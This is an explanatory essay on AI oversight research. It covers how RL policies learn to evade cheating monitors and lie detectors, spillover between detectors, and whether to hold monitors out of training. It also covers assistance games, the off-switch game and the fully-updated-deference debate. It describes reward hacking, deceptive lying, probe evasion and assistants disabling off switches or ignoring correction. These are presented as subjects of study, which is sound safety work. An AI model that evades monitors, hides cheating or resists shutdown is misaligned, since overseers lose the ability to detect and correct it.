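A test can lose its value even if nobody trains or selects on it. Suppose training penalises ten warning signs of cheating, and a held-out monitor also looks for ten, six of which are the same. A policy that learns to hide the ten penalised signs also hides six of the monitor's, even though training revealed nothing about that monitor. A swap test wouldn't detect this, because a held-out monitor doesn't influence training, so copies of the model trained with different monitors held out would be identical.

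Experiments in 2026 measured this effect, known as feedback spillover, in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model worked on programming problems where it could cheat by writing code that gave the right output only for a visible test. In each run, one detector's suspicion score lowered the reward, while the other detectors scored the same responses without affecting it. The detectors included a weaker and a stronger language model, each shown either the response alone or the trained model's reasoning as well. They also included two probes, which read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the responses, so a probe could get worse at detecting cheating only if the text changed.

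The researchers distinguished evasion from degradation. Evasion means cheating gets lower suspicion scores than before, so a threshold set before training misses more of it. Degradation means the scores for cheating and honest work overlap more, so no threshold separates them well. In one run, training against the weaker language model degraded the stronger one. The chance that the stronger model gave a cheating response a higher suspicion score than an honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%, because its scores for honest responses rose while its scores for cheating did not fall.

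The overall results were mixed:

- Evading the weaker monitor usually also meant evading the same monitor when it saw different material.
- Training against a probe degraded the language-model monitors, though with wide uncertainty.
- The policy rarely evaded the stronger monitor, and training against it made most of the other detectors better at recognising cheating.
- Most detectors got slightly worse even when no detector affected the reward, probably because the model's responses had changed.

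The figures for any particular pair of detectors are unreliable because they come from one model, one set of tasks and a few dozen runs. They do show that a developer can't assume two detectors are independent just because they work differently.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a clearer effect among language-model judges in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with a penalty from one judge, whose accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30%, 33% and 34%. The figures come from only three runs, and all four judges used the same prompt, which may have given them similar weaknesses.

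The four judges were about equally accurate before training, but when each served as the training monitor, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

The pattern in a monitor's mistakes can matter more than their number. The reward scheme gave 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and subtracted 3 for a flagged response. Against a monitor that is wrong at random 10% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time, earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, so honesty earns more even though the monitor misses one case of cheating in ten. If the same 10% of misses all came from one recognisable kind of cheating, a policy that found it could earn 3.5 every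 time. Monitors that share a pattern of mistakes are also likely to fail together.

Holding back a probe doesn't help, even if it reads a different part of the network. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), training used a harmfulness probe at layer 19, but probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. A newly fitted probe could still read the information. A developer who wants to use a probe as a final check should therefore keep some labelled examples to fit a new one after training.

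### A lie detector that chooses the labeller

FAR.AI, a research organisation, has studied a compromise between training on a detector and holding it back. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector only to decide who should label each response:

1. Experts label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive, and a probe learns to tell them apart.
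2. The probe scores a much larger set and flags the responses most likely to be deceptive.
3. Experts label the flagged responses. The rest go to cheaper labellers, who prefer a convincing lie to the truth.
4. A reward model learns to predict these labels, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

The experiments used simulated labellers, for whom a truthful response was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector caught a fraction t of lies at random, a lie would be worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is less than a truthful response when t is more than a third.

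*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that in these experiments, policies trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and became honest with detectors that caught more than about 80%. These thresholds are well above one third because a policy doesn't lie at random and can learn which lies the detector misses. In the worst cases, policies lied in more than 85% of responses.

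A strong penalty for moving away from the original model also favoured honesty. Training on fixed pairs of responses, so that the policy didn't explore for itself, did too, and it kept the rate of lying below 25% with realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave concede that their method doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because the highest-scoring policy still lies whenever the detector would miss it. The detector is also not held out of training, since its outputs reach the policy through the labels and the reward model. A developer would need a different detector to check the result.

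Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested whether the method still works with larger models. They trained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and kept each model's divergence from its starting point about the same. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of responses containing an undetected lie fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies.

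The detector doesn't account for all of the improvement. The larger models lied less even before reinforcement learning, and training kept them close to that starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this mattered about as much as the strength of the reward model's learned preference for undetected lies. The lies were also easy to verify because each one contradicted facts in the prompt, so a monitor that only read the conversation could have caught them.

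The method's main practical weakness is false alarms. The table, based on figures from Hollinsworth and colleagues, shows how many truthful responses the detector flagged when its threshold was set to catch 90% of lies.

| Model family | Detector trained on the same kind of data | Detector trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

The method saves little money when half of all truthful responses go to experts. A cheaper version drops the experts and gives a lower score to every response the detector flags. This version left about as many lies undetected as the original, even in a test with many false alarms.

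### How many measures to hold back

Developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as the approval of human raters. Neel Nanda, who worked on the experiments with judges, argues in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* that no principle makes this acceptable for a model's outputs but forbidden for its internals. Internals might reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. If so, training on them could fix problems that training on outputs would miss. Whether it does more harm than good is an empirical question.

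Bronson Schoen replies that developers should always have a detector in reserve. After training on behaviour, they can still check the model's written reasoning, and after training on the reasoning, they can still check the model's internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they have no detector left to check whether it has really gone. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the underlying point in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours aligned thoughts, but also unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

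Extending MacDermott's numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the developer has two tests, each right 90% of the time, whose mistakes are independent. The developer can keep both out of training, or train on one and save the other for the end. This example uses invented figures for the effect of training and for spillover.

| Use of the two tests | Models that are aligned | Misaligned models that pass the held-out tests | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Training runs per pass |
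|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold both back | 10% | 1% | 90% | 11 |
| Train on one; it helps | 30% | 10% | 79% | 3 |
| Train on one; it doesn't help | 10% | 10% | 50% | 6 |
| Train on one; it helps but spills over | 30% | 60% | 39% | 1.4 |

Keeping both tests out of training gives the most trustworthy result, but only for a developer who can afford about eleven training runs and has that many independent ideas to try. A developer who can afford only three might reasonably train on one test, if doing so really improves the model and leaves the other test reliable. If training on one test greatly weakens the other, the model will pass quickly, but the developer will have little reason to trust the result.

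Some evidence suggests that training on a model's internals can improve its behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters using only probes for harmfulness or dishonesty and a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a fixed probe, the model soon learned to satisfy it but kept its harmful behaviour. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful responses became much rarer and honesty improved.

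Nanda had expected such updating to work better but to make the trait harder to read afterwards. In these experiments, though, a newly fitted probe could still read the trait about as well as in the original model. That weakens one argument for not training on internals, although the new probe was the same general kind of detector as those used in training. Oddly, the models often reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless instead of refusing them, and it is unclear whether this change in behaviour would carry over to other situations.

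Wong and colleagues found that making penalties a larger part of the reward suppressed more cheating but also strengthened the incentive to evade the monitor. Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them stopped the model from changing its activations to evade a probe, but the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the beginning.

The essay recommends training on some strong and varied measures and keeping others, with different errors, out of training. It cites an experiment by Anthropic in which a model could use its reasoning to get past a monitor of its outputs or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both at once. It also points out that a developer who detects cheating can repair the task instead of penalising the model. If cheating is no longer rewarded, the model has no reason to cheat, and training puts much less pressure on it to evade the detector.

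This last option avoids most of the disagreement, but it works only for loopholes that someone can find and close. For other loopholes, the case for holding back at least one detector seems stronger, because without one a developer has no way to discover that training on the other detectors went wrong. Choosing which one to hold back is harder because spillover depends on the particular pair of detectors, so a developer would have to measure it in trial runs where the true rate of cheating is known.

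### An overseer that knows enough

Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the test can't detect bad behaviour. Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2016 and called it informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent that chooses an action y and an overseer that gives it a reward B(y). The overseer cares about the action's true value, U(y). Training the agent to maximise B(y) serves the overseer only if B(y) estimates U(y) as well as the agent could.

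An overseer that is smarter than the agent may still lack information it needs to judge the agent's work. Suppose an agent fills in some of the squares of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, and the overseer wants squares that belong to one of them. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the agent's squares are right. The overseer would need the full grid the agent had in mind.

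In this case the remedy is easy, because the agent can hand over the full grid as proof. In Arbital's other, harder example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Revealing a message would prove that a picture contains one, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. One proposal is to let the overseer see the agent's thinking as well as its action, but this requires some understanding of how the agent works.

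An overseer's knowledge and the secrecy of its method are separate requirements. An overseer that holds the full grid can tell the agent exactly how it will check the squares, because the agent can pass only by being right. Secrecy doesn't help an overseer that can't detect hidden messages, since it passes every picture anyway. Secrecy matters for detectors between these extremes, which can catch most bad behaviour but still make mistakes, because it keeps the agent from discovering those mistakes during training.

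The two requirements can also compete for the same source of information. An overseer learns more by reading the agent's reasoning, but if the reward depends on that reasoning, training will change it and make it less useful as a final check. Outside information, such as a reference answer, an expert's opinion or the result of running a program, also makes the overseer better informed. A developer who has it can use it to set the reward, and keep the agent's reasoning and internals for tests that never affect the reward.

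## Assistants that are not told the human's goal

Held-out tests work only while the AI doesn't know what the tester is looking for, and another approach to oversight relies on the AI not knowing what the human wants. An assistant that is unsure of the goal has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, because the human's reactions are evidence about what to do. Training can remove that uncertainty even if nobody shows the assistant the goal.

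### A shared reward that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the model that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the human's goal. The human knows θ, but the assistant starts with only a probability for each possible θ and has to infer the actual one from what the human does. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the assistant about θ, and the assistant has a reason to learn it.

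In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but a robot that inferred only a preference for staples would then make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

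### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use the same idea to ask when an assistant would let a human switch it off. The assistant is considering an action and has three choices. It can act immediately, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the assistant off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

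Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- Letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Waiting is better because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If the action is good with probability p ≥ ½, acting earns 2p − 1 and waiting earns p. The gain from waiting is 1 − p, the probability that the assistant is wrong. At p = 0.99 the gain is 0.01, and an assistant certain of the goal gains nothing by waiting.

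The assistant also has to treat the switch as evidence. If someone pressed it at random half the time, waiting would earn only 0.1, and acting at once would be better.

If the human also makes mistakes, choosing wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting earns p − e, which beats acting only if e is less than 1 − p. So the assistant defers only to a human who errs less often than it expects to err itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the assistant is certain, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs. They point out that ignoring the human is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human first communicates a preference. If the human in that model is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

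Even a small chance of mishearing the user can make it better for an assistant to act without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth notes that the assistant might mishear the answer. If it mishears a fraction e of answers, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so booking at once is better when the error rate is above about 1.2%. Neth also questions whether an AI would always value information. Some decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can favour avoiding information, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

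### Certainty learned in training

These results depend on the probability the assistant assigns to each goal, which its input alone doesn't determine. Even if the designers keep the goal out of every prompt and observation, training can produce an assistant that acts as if it knew the goal.

Suppose every simulated human in training likes the proposed action. Acting and waiting then both earn a reward of 1, so even a tiny penalty for waiting makes training favour acting. If only 60% of real users like the action, the trained assistant earns 0.2 on average, where deferring would have earned 0.6. The assistant has learned a fixed fact from reward alone, as did the agent at the fork whose good exit was always on the left.

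An assistant can learn not to ask even when the goals in training vary. Suppose 95% of simulated humans like the action and asking reduces the reward by 0.1. In training, the average reward is 0.9 for acting and 0.85 for asking, so the assistant learns to act. With the real users, the average reward is 0.2 for acting and would have been 0.5 for asking. A teacher that knew the goal would make this worse because it would never ask.

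*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) finds the same weakness in assistants that reason from an explicit model of human goals. An error in the model, such as a programmer's mistake in the reward function, can remove the assistant's incentive to obey a shutdown command. For a trained assistant, the goals used in training play the role of that model. Carey argues for systems that would still obey under weaker assumptions, for example if only one small, verified module worked correctly.

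Variety in the training goals helps only where the goals differ. For example, an assistant that trains on thousands of houses, all with pitched roofs, may be unsure what else the human wants but assume that the roof should be pitched.

### Building houses without seeing the plan

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where each possible arrangement of blocks counts as a goal. The human has a plan for a house, and the assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block earns +1 and each incorrect one earns −1. The researchers took the training goals from a much smaller collection of houses that people had designed, and kept other houses from that collection for testing.

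The assistant is a neural network with four outputs. It predicts the goal, the human's next action and the future reward, and it proposes an action of its own. A search program uses the predictions to try out sequences of moves, and the network learns to propose the moves that the search prefers. The true goal enters training in several places:

| Part of training | Goal in its input? | How the goal affects it |
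|---|---|---|
| Simulated human | Yes | It builds the house in the plan |
| Reward | Yes | It compares the blocks with the plan |
| Goal predictor | No | The plan is the correct answer it learns to predict |
| Predictor of human actions | No | It learns from a human who sees the plan |
| Critic (future reward) | No | It learns from rewards that depend on the plan |
| Policy | No | It learns from a search that uses the predicted plan |

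In use, the assistant sees only the blocks in place, who last changed each one, the players' positions and supplies, and the time. It also remembers earlier steps.

The last row of the table matters most for deference. The policy learns from the search, and a search that used the true plan would never need to watch the human first. This search averages over the predicted plans instead. If a spot should hold stone with probability 0.7 and stay empty with probability 0.3, placing stone there has an expected value of 0.4. If the probabilities are even, the expected value is zero, and the assistant does better to wait for more evidence. The policy can copy these choices because they depend only on what it can see. If the critic saw the plan, the choices would depend on the plan too, because the critic's values steer the search.

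Standard reinforcement learning did badly at this task. Early guesses about the house were mostly wrong and lost reward, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful tuning it built only 7.2% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27.0% with the same simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated human, and also ran a study with 16 people:

| Assistant | Share of house it built (simulation) | Simulated human's building actions | Helpfulness rated by real people (1 to 5) |
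|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The imitation-trained assistant is a weak baseline because it learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human assistant. But the human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, on houses it had never trained on. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others. The task has no off switch, so the study doesn't show whether the assistant would let someone stop it.

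The researchers also saw a mild form of learned certainty, in which the goal predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. They penalised it for moving away from the predictions it had made when each episode was first played, before it had trained on that episode's answer. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25.2% of new houses with this penalty and 18.1% without it. Each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

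### Signals that real people don't use

An assistant in training needs a human it can help, and a simulated human is much cheaper than a real one. Designers could train the assistant and the simulated human together, since they share a reward. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) computed such joint solutions in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simulated human learned to teach, the assistant interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human got more reward.

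The simulated human and the robot may settle on a code that no real person uses. In the paperclip example, suppose the simulated human makes two staples to ask for paperclips, and two paperclips to ask for staples. A simulated human who wants only paperclips earns 0 from its own staples and 90 from the robot's paperclips, compared with 92 under the natural code. Neither side can do better by changing alone, so training could get stuck there with almost the highest possible score. A real person who wants only paperclips would make two of them, receive 90 staples and end up with 2 paperclips.

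Such a code is fixed and shared only by the assistant and its training partner, so tests with the same partner would not reveal a problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that computing a joint solution assumes one can program both the assistant and the human, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the joint solution may still help in training people to be better teachers.

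Laidlaw and colleagues avoided joint training by fixing the simulated human before training the assistant. Of the eight simulated humans they compared, two had learned to build by reinforcement learning and were far too efficient, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two did worst when paired with other simulated humans. The best training partners combined imitation of 18 recorded building sessions with some planning, and finished about 26% of a house in three minutes.

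Keeping the human fixed stops the two sides from inventing a code together, but the assistant can still learn the quirks of its one partner. This could matter more for language models. The researchers suggest training chat assistants the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The simulated user might hint at its task in ways that people don't, and the assistant could also learn the quirks of the judge, which would be fixed too.

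### Correction in a single move

Some signals are easier for people to guess. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) derive such a signal from how a person would act alone and show that it can make a robot easier to correct.

In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. One possible shape is wide and needs both new blocks at the side. The other is tall and needs one at the side and one on top. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone building the wide shape would have to place a block at the side, while someone building the tall shape could start with either block. A side block is therefore twice as likely if the goal is wide. If the robot gave the wide shape a probability of b beforehand, it now gives it

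2b / (1 + b)

When b starts at 0.2, this reaches only ⅓, so the robot still expects the tall shape and puts its block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and adds the side block, so they build the tall shape either way. If the robot starts with more than ⅔ of its belief on the tall shape, a person who wants the wide one has no way to get it.

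A pragmatic robot also considers what the person could have done instead. A person who wanted the tall shape, and knew how the literal robot interprets blocks, would put a block on top to remove all doubt, so the robot infers from a side block that the person wants the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, this inference works however likely each shape seemed beforehand. Signaling this way takes no extra work, because the block belongs in the shape anyway.

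But the signal is still a convention, and someone who doesn't know it can be worse off with a robot that expects it. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape, and everyone places their first block as if they were building alone. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right for everyone who wants the wide shape but for only half of those who want the tall one, so it is right 60% of the time. If everyone used the signal, the pragmatic robot would always be right, so it does better overall than the literal robot only if more than half of people use the signal.

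Lazarski and Fisac reply to this kind of worry that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control even if its model of them is wrong. This reply has some merit, since a frustrated user can learn the signal, whereas no single move can correct the literal robot. Their evidence is proofs and calculations for the two shapes, so it doesn't show how many people would find the signal without help.

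### When the assistant has learned the goal

Even a well-trained assistant becomes less uncertain as it learns about the person it is helping. In the off-switch game, evidence that raises p, the probability that the assistant's action is good for the human, from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts the gain from deferring from 0.4 to 0.01. If uncertainty is the assistant's only reason to accept correction, that reason weakens as it learns. Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference.

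This is harmless if the assistant has learned the right goal, because an assistant that is right 99% of the time rarely needs stopping. The danger is that it becomes equally sure of a wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The humans try to switch it off, arguing that it doesn't yet know the colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, and carries on with red paperclips. The AI is uncertain only about the colour. It has ruled out the possibility that people don't want the paperclips at all, so no objection can convince it that they don't.

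The post also records an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the objection, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the two original papers on assistance games. Russell replies that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. If they had left out the true goal but included one 0.1% away from it, he says, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky answers that an AI can stop listening before it is certain. It stops when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, and then acts on the average of the goals that remain. He expects that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down would lead to an average far from what people value.

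They also disagree about what happens before that point. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the assistant's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, an assistant might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If watching the human reveals for certain whether the action is good, this plan is worth 0.6, the same as deferring. If the human also presses the wrong button 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.5 and disabling the switch is better. Russell answers that continuing to observe is an action too, which the assistant should propose and let the human veto unless observing is sure to be harmless. That works if the human's veto is more reliable than the assistant's judgement, which is the game's starting condition.

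An assistant has another reason to defer even when it knows exactly what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human may know some fact about the world that makes a plan disastrous. This reason lasts longer, but it also weakens as the assistant comes to know more than the human does.

The objection seems right that uncertainty is a limited safeguard. Uncertainty lets people correct mistakes that the designers allowed for, but it gives little protection if the designers left out a goal. The objection is weaker for an assistant that gets a new user and a new goal for each task, because much of the assistant's uncertainty returns every time. However, it doesn't become uncertain again about anything that all the training goals had in common.

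An assistant that is confident about a user's goal because of the user's behaviour can look the same from outside as one that is confident because of its training. Designers can tell them apart by testing the assistant with new users whose goals differ from those in training, and checking whether the goals to which it assigns 99% probability are right 99% of the time. This would be fairly easy with AssistanceZero, which predicts the goal separately from choosing an action. For an assistant without such a predictor, designers would have to measure how often it acts without asking and turns out to be wrong.
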